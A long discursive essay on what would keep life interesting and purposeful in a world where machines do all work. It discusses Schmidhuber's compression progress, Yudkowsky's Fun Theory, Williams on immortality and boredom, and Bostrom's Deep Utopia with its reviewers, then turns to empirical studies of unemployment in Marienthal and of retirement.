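The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a formal model of what makes things interesting, which he calls "compression progress". A learner has a record of past experience and a model that predicts some of it. The better the model, the shorter the record can be, because the learner needs to write down only what the model fails to predict. Schmidhuber measures the learner's reward by how much the record shrinks when the model improves:

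reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

(A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

Suppose a girl writes down the order in which church bells ring. At first she hears no pattern, and her record takes 1,000 bits. Then she notices that each bell usually moves one place along in every round. She can now replace the record with this rule and a list of exceptions, which together take 700 bits, so her reward is 300. If she studies the record for another month and finds nothing more, it still takes 700 bits and her reward is 0. The length of the rule has to count, because otherwise she could earn a reward by copying out the record and calling the copy a rule.

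On this model, noise and things we already know are both dull because we learn nothing from them. The girl may need 1,000 bits to record when hailstones hit the roof, and she will still need 1,000 after a year of listening. A ticking clock may take only 20 bits, but she already knew how clocks tick, so she can't get below 20.

Hail is dull even though nobody can predict it. Baras and Na'aman point out in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that many unexpected facts aren't surprising. Their readers had no reason to expect an abstract of exactly 190 words, but that number isn't surprising. Each hailstone is unexpected in the same way.

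The model also fits Yudkowsky's claim that learning is fun but uses up fun, which he illustrates with the Rubik's Cube. Someone solving a first cube may discover that a short series of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest unchanged, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. A second cube is still difficult, but the solver learns less from it, and even a larger cube adds few ideas as deep.

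Schmidhuber's formula explains interest better than it explains enjoyment. A woman in a hot bath may be perfectly happy without learning anything. The formula also ignores what people are learning about, so saving three hundred bits on a wallpaper pattern counts as much as saving three hundred on understanding one's brother, even though most people care more about the brother.

### Do clever people run out sooner?

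Suppose the girl takes thirty days to find the pattern in the bells and saves 10 bits a day. A quicker child finds the whole pattern on the first day, saving the same 300 bits, but is bored by the second and needs a new set of bells. It might therefore seem that we could make life more fun by making ourselves less intelligent, so that even a table leg would be a challenge.

Yudkowsky replies that cleverer minds have more to learn. A chimpanzee will never get bored with the mathematics of the Rubik's Cube, but only because it will never understand any of it. Similarly, the quicker child may hear a deeper pattern in the bells that cuts her record to 400 bits, saving 600 in total. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) ask more generally which activities each kind of mind could do without getting bored.

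As people learn, some problems become too easy to interest them, while others that were impossible become merely very hard. Yudkowsky thinks the supply of problems grows quickly, since the number a brain can represent increases exponentially with its size. Even if the number worth solving grew only as the square of brain size, he believes there would be more than anyone could bear to work through without moving on to a larger mind. His estimate is a guess, because nobody has counted these problems.

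He supports it with a puzzle about very simple computer programs. The puzzle is to find the largest number of steps a program of a given size can take before it stops, leaving out programs that never stop. The answers for the first five sizes are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single program can work out the answer for every size, which suggests that people would always need new ideas to go further.

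Yudkowsky calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, and admits that studying slightly larger programs forever doesn't sound like much of an adventure. Roko had a similar doubt about the later digits of pi. Mathematics may be inexhaustible, but that doesn't help someone who never liked it. One reader said he couldn't see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than making another table leg. He is right if the problem is only a slight variation on the last one, but not if it changes how he thinks about the others.

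### Getting better every year

Yudkowsky also thinks that each person's life should keep improving. In *Continuous Improvement* (2009) he asks whether people could escape the hedonic treadmill by improving their lives faster than they get used to the improvements. People don't get used to everything, and *The Five Tools of Hedonic Design*, an essay on the psychology of happiness, notes that escaping poverty does make them happier. But people in a post-instrumental world would already have escaped poverty.

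People tend to notice changes in proportion to what they already have, just as one more candle makes a bigger difference in a dark room than in a bright one. So Yudkowsky supposes that they need their lives to get 2% better every year. After 350 years, life would have to be about a thousand times better. If enjoyment grows as the cube of brain size, people could manage this with brains ten times as large. But the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so brains could grow tenfold at most eighty times, which would take 28,000 years. If enjoyment grew only in proportion to brain size, the atoms would run out after about 9,300 years.

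If people were satisfied with a fixed amount of improvement each year, they could go on for much longer, perhaps until the end of the universe. The numbers are partly a joke, but they show how quickly a demand for steady percentage growth becomes impossible to meet.

People may not need their lives to improve at all. A man who sings as well at sixty as he did at fifty, with the same friends, doesn't usually think his life has gone wrong. He might think so if he expected nothing good to happen again, but that is a different complaint from a lack of improvement. Yudkowsky also sees a danger in growing too fast, because people need time to make sense of their experiences before they take on new ones.

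### Discovery and pleasant surprises

Another law in *31 Laws of Fun* is that telling people truths they haven't worked out for themselves doesn't always help them. One of Yudkowsky's readers feared that nobody would have the joy of discovery once people could copy knowledge between brains. Learning the slow way would then mean pretending that the fast way didn't exist. But Suits's Seeker didn't have to pretend that he couldn't look up his answers, just as someone reading a detective story doesn't have to pretend that it has no last page.

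Yudkowsky extends this to a whole life. He once played a computer game that showed him at the start every ability he could acquire later, which he thought was a mistake. He asks readers to imagine two worlds in which people gain new powers as they get older. In one, everybody knows what the powers are, while in the other, older people refuse to discuss some of them and the young have to wait to find out. He thinks he would feel a stronger will to live in the second world, because he would want to see what happened next.

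Yudkowsky admits that he knows of no experiment to support this, and several game designers told him he was wrong. They said that players who choose without knowing the consequences often regret their choices. One designer compared it to attending a university that won't tell students what they need to graduate. Yudkowsky accepted that designers can't simply hide the information from players who must make irreversible choices. Likewise, in life, a girl of twelve may enjoy not knowing what falling in love will be like, but she should learn about pregnancy early enough to be prepared.

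Surprises may not add to total happiness either. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines the happiness of a program that learns from rewards as what it gets minus what it expected. Suppose a woman worked this way and received a birthday present worth 10. If she expected nothing, opening it would give her 10 − 0 = 10 units of happiness. If her brother had told her about it the week before, she would have got the 10 units then, and opening it would give her 10 − 10 = 0. Her total is the same in both cases, so keeping the present secret only delays her happiness.

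Yudkowsky wants people to have a "justified expectation of pleasant surprises", and this definition makes that difficult. If the woman had learned to expect surprises worth 10 every year, a surprise worth 10 would leave her at 0. Daswani and Leike consider their definition compatible with research on humans, but it must be incomplete, because people enjoy parties that turn out exactly as well as they expected. People can also know that something good is coming and still enjoy finding out what it is.

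### Events that matter later

Yudkowsky thinks that emotional involvement depends partly on consequences. If a tiger in a video game catches a player, she starts again, and it makes little difference to the rest of her life. People could alter their brains so that games moved them as deeply as real events do. But he thinks that anyone who attaches happy feelings to whatever is easiest to arrange has stopped caring about a good life and is just maximizing happiness, which they could do as well by stimulating their brain's pleasure centers.

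That seems too quick, because people cry over novels without wanting electrical stimulation of their brains. Still, he is right that lasting consequences give people something that separate episodes don't. If a woman insults her sister in March, she may spend April deciding whether to apologize, and by June they may understand each other better as a result. Other people also keep creating new difficulties. Yudkowsky tells novelists that life will never become boringly easy for their characters as long as the characters can make things difficult for each other.

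### Elina Makropulos

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that even a life full of such events would have to become unbearable if it went on forever. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos has been 42 for 300 years because her father gave her an elixir of life. Nothing interests her any more, so she refuses another dose and dies.

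Williams didn't think that death is usually a good thing. People have desires that give them a reason to stay alive, which he called "categorical" desires. A man may want his tooth filled only if he is going to be alive anyway, but he may want to stay alive in order to see his daughter grow up. As long as he has desires of the second kind, it is bad for him to die. Williams thought that an immortal person would eventually run out of them. His argument runs roughly like this:

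1. Immortality is worth wanting for a person only if she herself is the one who goes on living, and if her future life is suitably connected to what she wants now.
2. Either her character stays much the same forever, or it keeps changing.
3. If it stays the same, then sooner or later everything that could mean something to someone of that character will already have happened to her, and she will be bored.
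4. If it keeps changing, the later person may no longer be her, or may care about things that give her no reason now to want that future.
5. So immortality isn't worth wanting.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer disputed the third step in 1994. He granted that some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can, for example, may not want to climb it again. But he argued that people can keep returning to other pleasures, such as music, good food, sex and prayer, if they leave enough time in between. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom*, a reader made the same point about strawberries. Eating them every six months may never be quite as good as the first time, but it needn't keep getting worse.

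Williams could reply that strawberries are nice for someone who is alive anyway, but not much of a reason to stay alive. That may be true of strawberries, but it seems less true of the ferry clerk's suppers with his sister. They have had hundreds, and he still wants the next one, partly because she will have something new to tell him. Fischer also thought critics hold immortality to an unfair standard, since ordinary lives contain plenty of boredom and are still worth living.

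Yudkowsky answers that people's minds should keep growing, which makes the fourth step a more serious problem for him. But people change a great deal in ordinary lives too. A seven-year-old girl who wants to live in a tree house may become a tax lawyer who doesn't, and we don't usually think she would have been better off dying at eight. Fischer argued that such changes are acceptable if they come about through experience and reflection rather than brainwashing. Yudkowsky also wants to live one more day, and expects to want the same tomorrow, rather than claiming to want eternity all at once. Someone like this doesn't need to see now why she would care about the year 10,000, as long as the person she is in 9,999 can see it.

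She can also stop extending her life, as Elina did. Williams's argument is about living forever, so even if it succeeds, it isn't a reason to refuse a life of a few centuries.

### Should people edit out boredom?

Yudkowsky strongly opposes the idea that people who can redesign their minds should remove boredom. *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would take away most of the future's value. He thinks repetition doesn't matter for activities as basic as breathing or as general as thinking. People should want novelty at the levels in between, where a video game with slightly different colors is still the same game. Aliens without this kind of boredom might play the most exciting level of the most exciting game forever.

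One reader asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since many people go on winning in the same way for years and enjoy the money and status it brings. Another pointed out that some people love bowling, and some play the same racing game thousands of times. Since Yudkowsky bases the good future on what people want on reflection, he should probably let the bowlers keep bowling. But few of them would want to do nothing but bowl for a thousand years.

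Boredom is an unpleasant feeling that usually comes with a wish to do something else, and it also matters which of the two people remove. Suppose a woman no longer has the unpleasant feeling, but still loses interest in a card game after the fiftieth hand and goes to the piano. She seems to have lost very little. If she lost the wish too, she might still be playing cards in fifty years. Williams thought that one could keep an immortal person content by taking away his awareness of other interests and possibilities, but that this would diminish him, since people sometimes avoid boredom only because they don't notice enough.

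Boredom is useful mainly when there is something better to do. A passenger stuck on a train for six hours with nothing to read would lose nothing by switching off their boredom. Likewise, if people had exhausted everything worth doing, as Williams feared, boredom could no longer lead them to something better, and it might be kind to remove it. Removing it would therefore be most reasonable if Yudkowsky is wrong about how much there is to discover, because if he is right, people would lose a useful motive to look for new things.

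Peer could say that his life is going very well. He is happy, he is doing what he wants, and he would presumably refuse to be changed back. A hedonist would have to agree, and a desire theorist might. But the exoself changes him in a way that growing up doesn't. The girl who became a lawyer could explain how she came to care about the law, whereas nothing Peer learned from group theory gave him a reason to take up woodwork. While he was writing operas, he would probably have found the prospect as dismal as Yudkowsky does.

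Along with his interest in mathematics, Peer has lost the interest Egan says he once had in the Elysians, the other people in his world. If one of them came to the workshop now, Peer would probably want the visit to be short so that he could get back to making table legs.

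## Which purposes survive when machines do everything better?

Peer carves his table legs one at a time, although the computer he lives in could presumably produce all 200,000 at once. He has no reason to have the computer do it, because the exoself gave him a passion for making table legs rather than having them. Most people who carve wood care at least a little about the result. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what such people would have left to do in a "solved world", a post-instrumental world whose people can also redesign their own minds.

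Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes Bostrom's book as a week of lectures by an older Bostrom, during which students interrupt him, the lights go out, and a dean cuts one lecture short. Bostrom tries out ideas more often than he defends them, so several of his answers are closer to suggestions than conclusions.

### Losing the job and losing the point

Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In "shallow redundancy", machines do the paid work, but people still have plenty of other things to do, such as hobbies, art, sport, conversation and enjoying nature. He thinks they would need a culture that taught them to do these things well. In "deep redundancy", effort outside work loses its point too, because technology directly gives people whatever they were making the effort to get.

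A baker who loses his job to a machine faces shallow redundancy, and he now has time to get fit, learn Portuguese and dig the garden. The redundancy becomes deep when a pill can make him fit, an edit to his brain can give him Portuguese, and a robot can dig the garden for him.

A few jobs might survive for a while. Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians, whose customers may want a human even if a machine has all the same abilities (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*). Chace, another reviewer, says people would lose even jobs that require a conscious worker if machines became conscious. That follows if customers only want someone conscious, but a dying man, for example, may want a priest who is mortal too.

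Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and the meaning of human life. If that connection exists, even the shallow problem is serious. But the baker can still bake for his friends, with as much skill and care as before. He has lost the customers who needed his bread, and whether his life has lost meaning as a result depends on which kind of usefulness he cared about.

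### The gym, the shops and the nursery

Suppose a man swims in a cold lake every morning for his heart and his waistline, because he likes the water, and because an old school friend swims at the same hour. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition people's bodies while they sleep. With these robots, the man would no longer need to swim for his heart or waistline, but he could still swim to enjoy the water and see his friend.

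The swimmer might still give up the lake within a month of getting the robots, even after saying for years that he loved it. According to Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, Bostrom finds that much of what people call intrinsically valuable is in large part instrumental, and loses its appeal when it is no longer useful. The swimmer needn't have been lying, since he may have enjoyed the cold partly because he thought it was good for him.

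Shopping seems easier to give up. EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work*, an interview with Bostrom, raises the possibility of an algorithm that shops better than the shopper. If a woman needs a coat, it sends the one she would have chosen after three afternoons in town. She misses the surprise of finding out that she looks good in green, but she may prefer to have the three afternoons. Choosing a birthday present for a friend is different because, even if the algorithm found a nicer scarf, the woman wouldn't have chosen it herself.

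Learning would probably survive longer than either. Bostrom told Bi that to do it for us, a machine would have to read the state of perhaps trillions of connections in the brain, work out what they encoded, and change them without damaging what they already held or altering the person's character too much. If it could, he suggests, people might save some of their ignorance for later, like champagne from a good year. The AI Philosopher claims that people would put little or no value on intelligence they got from a chip, because they hadn't worked for it. But someone who grew up speaking two languages may treasure both without remembering any work to learn them.

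Raising children is the hardest case. Arena Magazine describes an AI nanny who is attentive, stimulating and "flawed in all the right ways". If the child would be better off with her, a parent who insists on doing the job seems to be putting himself first. Bostrom replies to Bi that a parent and child already have a relationship, and that continuing it has value. If a robot took the father's place and looked and behaved so much like him that nobody could tell, the child would still have lost her father, and anyone who cares about truth in relationships can regard that as bad.

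This is convincing for a child of six. It is less convincing for a newborn, who has no shared history with anyone. If the nanny took over in the first week, the child would soon have a history with her, and Bostrom's argument would then count against giving the child back. So the parents of a newborn need another reason, such as that they want to love this child and the child will probably want to have been loved by them. Reasons like these can outweigh a slightly worse bedtime, but not serious neglect, for which courts already take children away from their parents.

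Chace also mentions that parenting wouldn't fill enough of a very long life. Spending twenty years raising a child takes up a quarter of an eighty-year life, but only 5% of a four-hundred-year one. The relationship can last much longer than the upbringing, though adult children may not need daily contact with their parents.

### Five rings of defense

The Independent reports that Bostrom sets out "five rings of defence" against futility. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, similarly reads the book as a series of solutions for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

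The outermost ring is pleasure. People in a solved world could feel wonderful all the time, and Bostrom asks readers not to sneer at this just because the nearest things they know are drugs and pornography. Alexander imagines a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. Engineers could add the feeling that everything is deeply meaningful, since drugs sometimes produce it already. These feelings would end boredom and the misery of feeling useless, but they wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks the walker has no good reason to be so happy.

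The next ring is the quality of experience, which concerns what people are aware of as well as how good it feels. Two women may be equally happy while one looks at a blank wall and the other follows a Bach fugue, but the second has something worth being happy about. With better minds, people could appreciate works of art and scientific truths that nobody can grasp today. Appreciation is still passive, though, and some people would also want to take an active part in something.

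They could turn to autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake. The woman might sing, dance or go for a walk, and no machine can do her dancing for her. This ring restores effort and skill but doesn't supply much to aim at, and people often want a goal. The swimmer can splash about happily for half an hour, but he may want to see whether he can reach the island.

If the swimmer decides to try to reach the island, he has given himself an artificial purpose. Bostrom's example is climbing Everest when a helicopter could fly there. Suits would call such a climb a game. The climb brings back suspense and the chance of failure. But a purpose someone adopts just to have one is easy to drop. When the swimmer is cold and halfway to the island, he may remember that he chose it only to make the morning more interesting.

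Bostrom briefly mentions places where the helpful machines would be absent, so that a climber who fell would really die. Alexander likes this idea best, although he wonders what should happen if she lay in a crevasse shouting that she had changed her mind. Her case also shows how one sort of purpose can turn into another, since she took up the mountain to have something to climb but would want to get out of the crevasse to survive.

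Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists understood weightlifting well enough, a computer could work out from a man's genes and training exactly how much he would lift next year. Among the few people with the best genes, the winner would be whoever never missed a session, and a contender who missed one for his mother's funeral would be out of contention. That sounds dreadful to watch. But a lifter who knows that he will manage 140 kilos in March if he trains still has to train, and the lift will still be hard. Perfect prediction would do more harm to people who lift to see who wins than to people who like lifting.

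The last ring is what Bostrom calls "sociocultural entanglement", which covers people's ties to each other and to their traditions. A man might look after someone he loves, or make her a gift by hand to express his feelings. These ties can give him things to do that he didn't invent to keep himself busy and that a machine can't simply do in his place. But they offer little to a person without friends or traditions, and the tasks they provide are mostly small, so they won't give anyone a purpose as large as ending a famine.

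### Why a machine can't stand in

Purposes of this last sort are what Bostrom calls natural purposes. People have them anyway, whether or not they were looking for something to strive for. Most of today's natural purposes, such as growing food or curing the sick, would disappear in a solved world because machines would achieve them first. Some would survive because of what they are purposes to do. Compare two wishes that a woman called Anna might have:

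1. Anna wants a good supper on the table.
2. Anna wants Ben to cook her a supper.

A machine can satisfy Anna's first wish better than Ben can, but it can't satisfy her second by cooking, however well it cooks, because Ben is part of what she wants. If Ben cares about Anna, her second wish gives him a reason to cook, whether or not he is good at it.

Alexander gives other examples from the book. Nobody can send a robot to church on Easter or have it fast for them on Yom Kippur. A hard-working grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, and only they can do it. Competition for status would probably survive as well, since *New Book Summary* lists status among the things that would still be limited. Even if everyone had a palace, they couldn't all have the most admired one. Status is also a natural purpose, but it offers little comfort because people can only gain it by moving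 ahead of others.

Ben's purpose depends on Anna caring who cooks, and she could adjust her mind so that she no longer did. But she would need a reason to do that, and she has none if she likes wanting things from Ben. Friends can already stop caring about each other without any technology, and people don't usually conclude from this that their friends' wishes give them no real reasons today.

A more awkward possibility is that Anna wants Ben to cook mainly because it shows he is willing to give something up for her. If Ben has three hundred years of free evenings ahead of him, an evening in the kitchen is almost no sacrifice, though it would be a considerable one for a tired man with a job. Still, he can spend that evening with only so many people, and he has chosen to spend it on her.

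Alexander also has doubts about religion. He thinks that if superintelligent people worked out which religion was true, faith and mystery would disappear and going to church would feel like doing one's taxes. That doesn't seem to follow. Some believers are already certain, and not all of them find prayer a formality, just as a man who is certain that his wife loves him needn't find dinner with her a formality. But if atheism turned out to be true, worship would lose its point for most people, though they could still honor their grandmothers.

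### When a friend supplies the purpose

Some people want to make a difference to somebody else, and the book offers them a solution that Alexander finds a little gimmicky. A man vows to be sad unless his friend climbs Everest. If he doubts that he can keep the vow, he has his brain altered so that he will be sad unless she does. She now has to climb the mountain to save him from sadness. He agrees to this because he also wants to make a difference, which he does by giving her something to do.

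Her reason to climb is real, because he will be miserable if she stays at home, and his misery matters even though he arranged it. Similarly, if a man set fire to his own shed to give his neighbor a fire to put out, the neighbor should still put it out.

But the arrangement is a poor one. Suppose his happiness is 10 without the vow. With it, his happiness stays at 10 if she reaches the top and drops to 4 if she fails. Her climb now makes a difference of 6 units to him, but even if she succeeds, he is no happier than he would have been without the vow. The vow is worth making only if having these purposes is good enough for them to justify the risk to him, and anyone who doubts the value of artificial purposes will doubt that too.

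Most favors between friends aren't like this. Imagine a retired stonemason who has been moping since machines took over his trade. His sister asks him to build a bread oven in her yard because he needs something to do. Suppose she has no interest in bread and never lights the oven. If he finds out, he will probably feel like a schoolboy whose teacher sent him to deliver an empty envelope. She did want him to cheer up, but he could have done that without building an oven.

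Now suppose she thought of the idea because her brother was moping, but liked it more the longer she considered it. She looks forward to baking in an oven he built, and she would be disappointed if he stopped halfway. One test is whether she would still want the oven if he became busy and cheerful tomorrow. If she would, his purpose is as real as that of most of the things people do for each other, even though she first thought of it as a kindness. Otherwise, they are playing a game that only she knows is a game.

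He might not mind if his sister told him she had invented the job for him. He could be touched and build her the oven anyway, perhaps as a present, which would give him a purpose she didn't plan.

Alexander suggests a more natural version of the Everest vow, in which someone competes in a sport the whole community cares about, such as football at the World Cup. The fans really will be sad if their team loses, and few of them became fans to give the players something to do.

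### Interesting, fulfilling, rich, purposeful, meaningful

People who fear that life in a solved world would be empty may be afraid of several different things. Bostrom discusses interestingness, fulfillment, richness, purpose and meaning separately, and a life can have some of these while lacking others. A nun who has said the same prayers for fifty years may have a clear purpose and a meaningful life without much variety. A spy whose life has been rich and interesting may no longer see any purpose in it. A pastry cook may be fulfilled because the work uses everything he is good at, even though his life would not interest an observer.

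Interestingness may be the most likely of the five to run out. Bostrom allows that a person might get everything she could from Shakespeare after a few decades of study. He contrasts this with a cup of tea, which is never thrilling but is just as good a century later. He also argues that if only new experiences mattered, life would be at its best in infancy, because no lecture is as novel as a first toy xylophone. Adults learn less in proportion to what they know, but they can think about more complicated things. A mind that had stopped growing might still produce endlessly changing patterns from fixed rules, as a kaleidoscope does.

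According to Alexander, Bostrom also suggests that people who were running out of art could change their standards of interestingness a little, so as to notice finer differences. That is reasonable if the differences are real, as they are for someone learning to taste wine, but it would be cheating if people merely decided to call the same wine interesting again.

Bostrom has more trouble with meaning. As Hammerton describes the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts were entirely redundant couldn't meet that condition. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate good things, with better opportunities to do so than people have now, and asks why this isn't enough. His own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", allows for meaning in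 such lives. The name suggests a purpose that takes in much of a person's life and reaches beyond it.

Suppose two women love the same coral reef. One spent thirty years saving it. The other was born after machines had made it safe, and she has learned the name of every fish and takes visitors out to see them. It would be strange to call the second woman's life meaningless, but the first woman's seems to have something more. So Bostrom is probably right that a meaningful life doesn't require producing value, though Metz's condition may still be one of the things that make a life more meaningful.

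If so, a solved world would contain less of one good and much more of several others, and we would need to know whether the trade was worth it. Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't tell us, because he never explains how to weigh different values against each other, and that he doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. Bostrom's best reply is that his book had a different aim, which was to use extreme conditions to reveal what our values consist of, as a particle accelerator does for matter. Some comparisons are also easy without exact weights, and a mother whose daughter has leukemia doesn't need a theory to prefer a world that has cured it. But Hammerton's complaint about weighing values still applies to closer choices, such as the one between a solved world and a world that had cured every disease but left people to grow their own food.

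### Whose utopia?

The economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he found it hard to care about Bostrom's question. He is more curious about what vastly more capable creatures would do than about what people like himself might do among them, and he thinks people like him are unlikely to stay rich, at peace and in control for long. Bostrom can answer that he doesn't have to predict such a world to ask whether it would be good. He also argues that humanity may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, so it would be better to start thinking about it before then.

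Hanson's other, deeper criticism is that Bostrom's values are those of left-wing academics in rich Western countries. He points out that Bostrom writes little in the book about honor, enjoying the grief of conquered people, or having a vast number of descendants.

Honor could survive too, since people can still keep their word and lose face. Conquest needs victims, and most of us would want would-be conquerors to compete at games like chess instead. So Bostrom's five rings could accommodate more of these values than Hanson implies, but we can't use them to decide which values people should be free to pursue. Hanson also expects cultures to change enormously. If he is right, people in a solved world may find our worries about purpose as odd as we find an aristocrat's worries about dueling, though that wouldn't show that our worries were mistaken.

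### Is meaning already here?

Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, thinks the worry starts from a mistake about meaning. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster.) He thinks people overlook the ordinary meanings around them because they suppose real meaning must be somewhere else, perhaps in a divine order or in the future. Some fear that if AI satisfied every desire, there would be nothing left to hope for. Chapman says this may be good, because hope distracts people from what is actually happening.

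He is right that the meaning of a supper with friends doesn't depend on what happens in the year 3000. But much of what people now find meaningful involves looking a little way ahead. A woman planting a quince tree is thinking about the fruit, and her afternoon would be different if she didn't care whether the tree lived. Bostrom's later rings would give her something to look forward to, though it might be as small as baking a quince tart for her brother.

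Chapman also says that meanings fade all the time and that new ones always replace them. People do get over love affairs and forget the public quarrels of a few years ago. But those examples come from a world where people kept needing each other's help, so they are limited evidence about a world where nobody does.

He adds that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many people enjoy the company at work more than the work. Bostrom, in Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, says that many people's self-esteem rests on contributing something, such as providing for their families, and that they could no longer do this if AI surpassed them at everything. Both may be right, since a man who cleans offices at night may find the cleaning tedious and still be proud that it pays for his daughter's shoes. If machines took over, he would gladly stop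 cleaning, but he might miss providing for her.

Chapman suggests that a much improved form of village life could offer company without the tedium. This is close to Bostrom's last ring. In the old villages, though, people who couldn't stand each other still harvested together because otherwise everyone would have gone hungry. In the improved village they would need another reason to come together, and unpopular people might not be invited.

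## Evidence from people who do not have to work

When the only factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed during the Great Depression, most of the residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village's 478 families and reported in 1933 that it had become less lively, even though people had more free time to enjoy each other's company. Residents let their club memberships lapse and borrowed fewer books, although the library had stopped charging for loans. The researchers also watched the main street from a window and saw that the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often.

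Poverty must explain some of this, because a man who hasn't eaten properly for a month may walk slowly whether or not anyone needs him. The women were just as poor, though, and their days stayed more structured. Many had also lost factory jobs, but they still had children to feed and clothes to mend. Perhaps it helped that their families needed them, or perhaps just that they had something to do by noon.

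### What a job supplies

Jahoda later argued that a job meets several needs besides money. According to *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025), it gives people a timetable, keeps them active, widens their circle of acquaintances, gives them a recognized place in society, and lets them join in collective enterprises "where they can feel useful". Only the last is about usefulness. A choir that rehearsed every morning could supply most of the others, although choirs tend to enforce attendance less strictly than factories do.

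Ninety years after the first study, the regional employment service offered a job to everyone in the same municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped design the scheme as an experiment. They matched the first 62 people in pairs by age, sex, education, health and work history, then randomly chose one person in each pair to start work in December 2020 and the other to wait until April 2021. Some participants found subsidized jobs with ordinary employers. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they gardened, looked after children, restored furniture and helped elderly neighbors. Nobody refused the job, although they could have done so without losing their benefits.

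In February 2021, when only people in the first group had started work, 43 people answered most of the survey. On scales from 0 to 1, the first group averaged 0.73 for well-being and the second 0.58. On an index of the benefits Jahoda described, plus freedom from financial strain, the groups averaged 0.68 and 0.57. The effect of having a job was probably about twice as large as these differences, because some people in the first group had not yet found one. The scheme had no clear effect on physical health or attitudes to risk. Kasy and Lehner had expected this, and take it as a sign that the participants weren't just giving answers to please the researchers.

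The separate parts of the index are more informative about usefulness. Freedom from financial strain rose by 0.20 and social recognition by 0.14, but the sense of collective purpose rose by only 0.06, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. The true effect on purpose might have been zero or as large as the effect on recognition. So the experiment shows that a job helped these people, but not that it helped by making them feel useful.

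The first group's income was also about €390 a month higher than the second's, which complicates the comparison. A 2022 experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, which Kasy and Lehner cite, avoided this problem by giving some of 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and others the same amount of money without work. Paid work improved their psychological well-being much more than money alone did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. But people in a refugee camp have very little else to do, and someone with hobbies and many friends might have preferred the money without the work.

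One result from Austria suggests that social status matters apart from what people do. In February 2021 the second group had only just begun training, but they rated their social status at 0.61, compared with 0.50 among similar unemployed people in other towns. Those who had started work rated theirs no higher. The promise of a job may have been enough for people to feel they had a place in society. However, only about a third of the people in the other towns answered the survey, and they may not have been typical.

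The employment service created many of these jobs because people needed something to do, much as the stonemason's sister thought of her bread oven because he was moping. Governments have done this before. *The paradox of work* (Harford, 2026) describes how the Roosevelt administration hired thousands of unemployed Americans in the late 1930s to write guidebooks, children's books and local histories. A job created for the worker's sake can still help other people. Travelers need guidebooks, and the elderly residents of Marienthal presumably wanted the help, although in a post-instrumental world they would already have had it.

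### Retiring from unemployment

A man who retires after three years out of work is no more useful the day after than the day before. He gets up at the same time and has about the same income. If he was unhappy because he was useless, retiring shouldn't make him happier.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that unemployed people become more satisfied with their lives when they retire. They used an annual survey in which the same Germans rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The sample in their 2011 working paper of the same title included about 2,800 people who retired at 50 or older and didn't intend to go back to work, of whom 696 had been unemployed for a long time. Average satisfaction among the unemployed rose from 6.1 in the year before retirement to 6.5 in the year after, while it stayed at about 7.2 among people who retired from a job.

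The researchers think the explanation is a social norm. People expect a healthy man of 58 to have a job, and he expects it of himself, so he feels he is failing while he doesn't have one. Nobody expects a pensioner to work, so when he retires he meets the standards of his new group without changing anything he does. VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* puts this gain at about 0.3 points for a typical man, compared with 0.2 points for getting married.

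Other studies in the working paper support this explanation. In Britain, the gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people is smaller where unemployment is high, and researchers have found the same pattern in Australia, South Africa and Germany. The gap is also smaller where voters gave less support to cutting unemployment benefits, which suggests that people there believe less strongly that everyone ought to work. In Marienthal, nearly everyone was out of work and they were still miserable, which seems to contradict the explanation. But they were also very poor, and they probably still thought of themselves as factory workers in the first year after the factory closed.

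The end of job hunting might explain the gain instead. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes the journalist Catherine Rampell's remark that, ironically, hope keeps people unhappy while they are unemployed. A man of 60 who keeps applying for jobs may keep getting rejected until he retires. VoxEU reports that men who had been looking for work gained nearly 0.7 points, so Rampell is probably partly right. But men who hadn't been looking also gained, so relief from rejection can't be the whole explanation.

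Another possibility is that people retire when their lives are already improving. On a poster about the study, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report that the gain was even larger for people whose retirement was imposed on them, which makes this explanation less likely. They also found a larger gain for men than for women. Women who first became unemployed shortly before they retired hardly gained at all, perhaps because they had faced less pressure to have a job.

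Retired people who had been unemployed were still about 0.7 points less satisfied than those who had worked until retirement, but they were also poorer and less healthy. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that these retirees returned to the level of satisfaction they had reported before losing their jobs. This is some evidence against the view that people must earn their leisure by working right up to retirement before they can enjoy it. But nearly all of them had worked for many years before losing their jobs, so we can learn little from it about people who never work.

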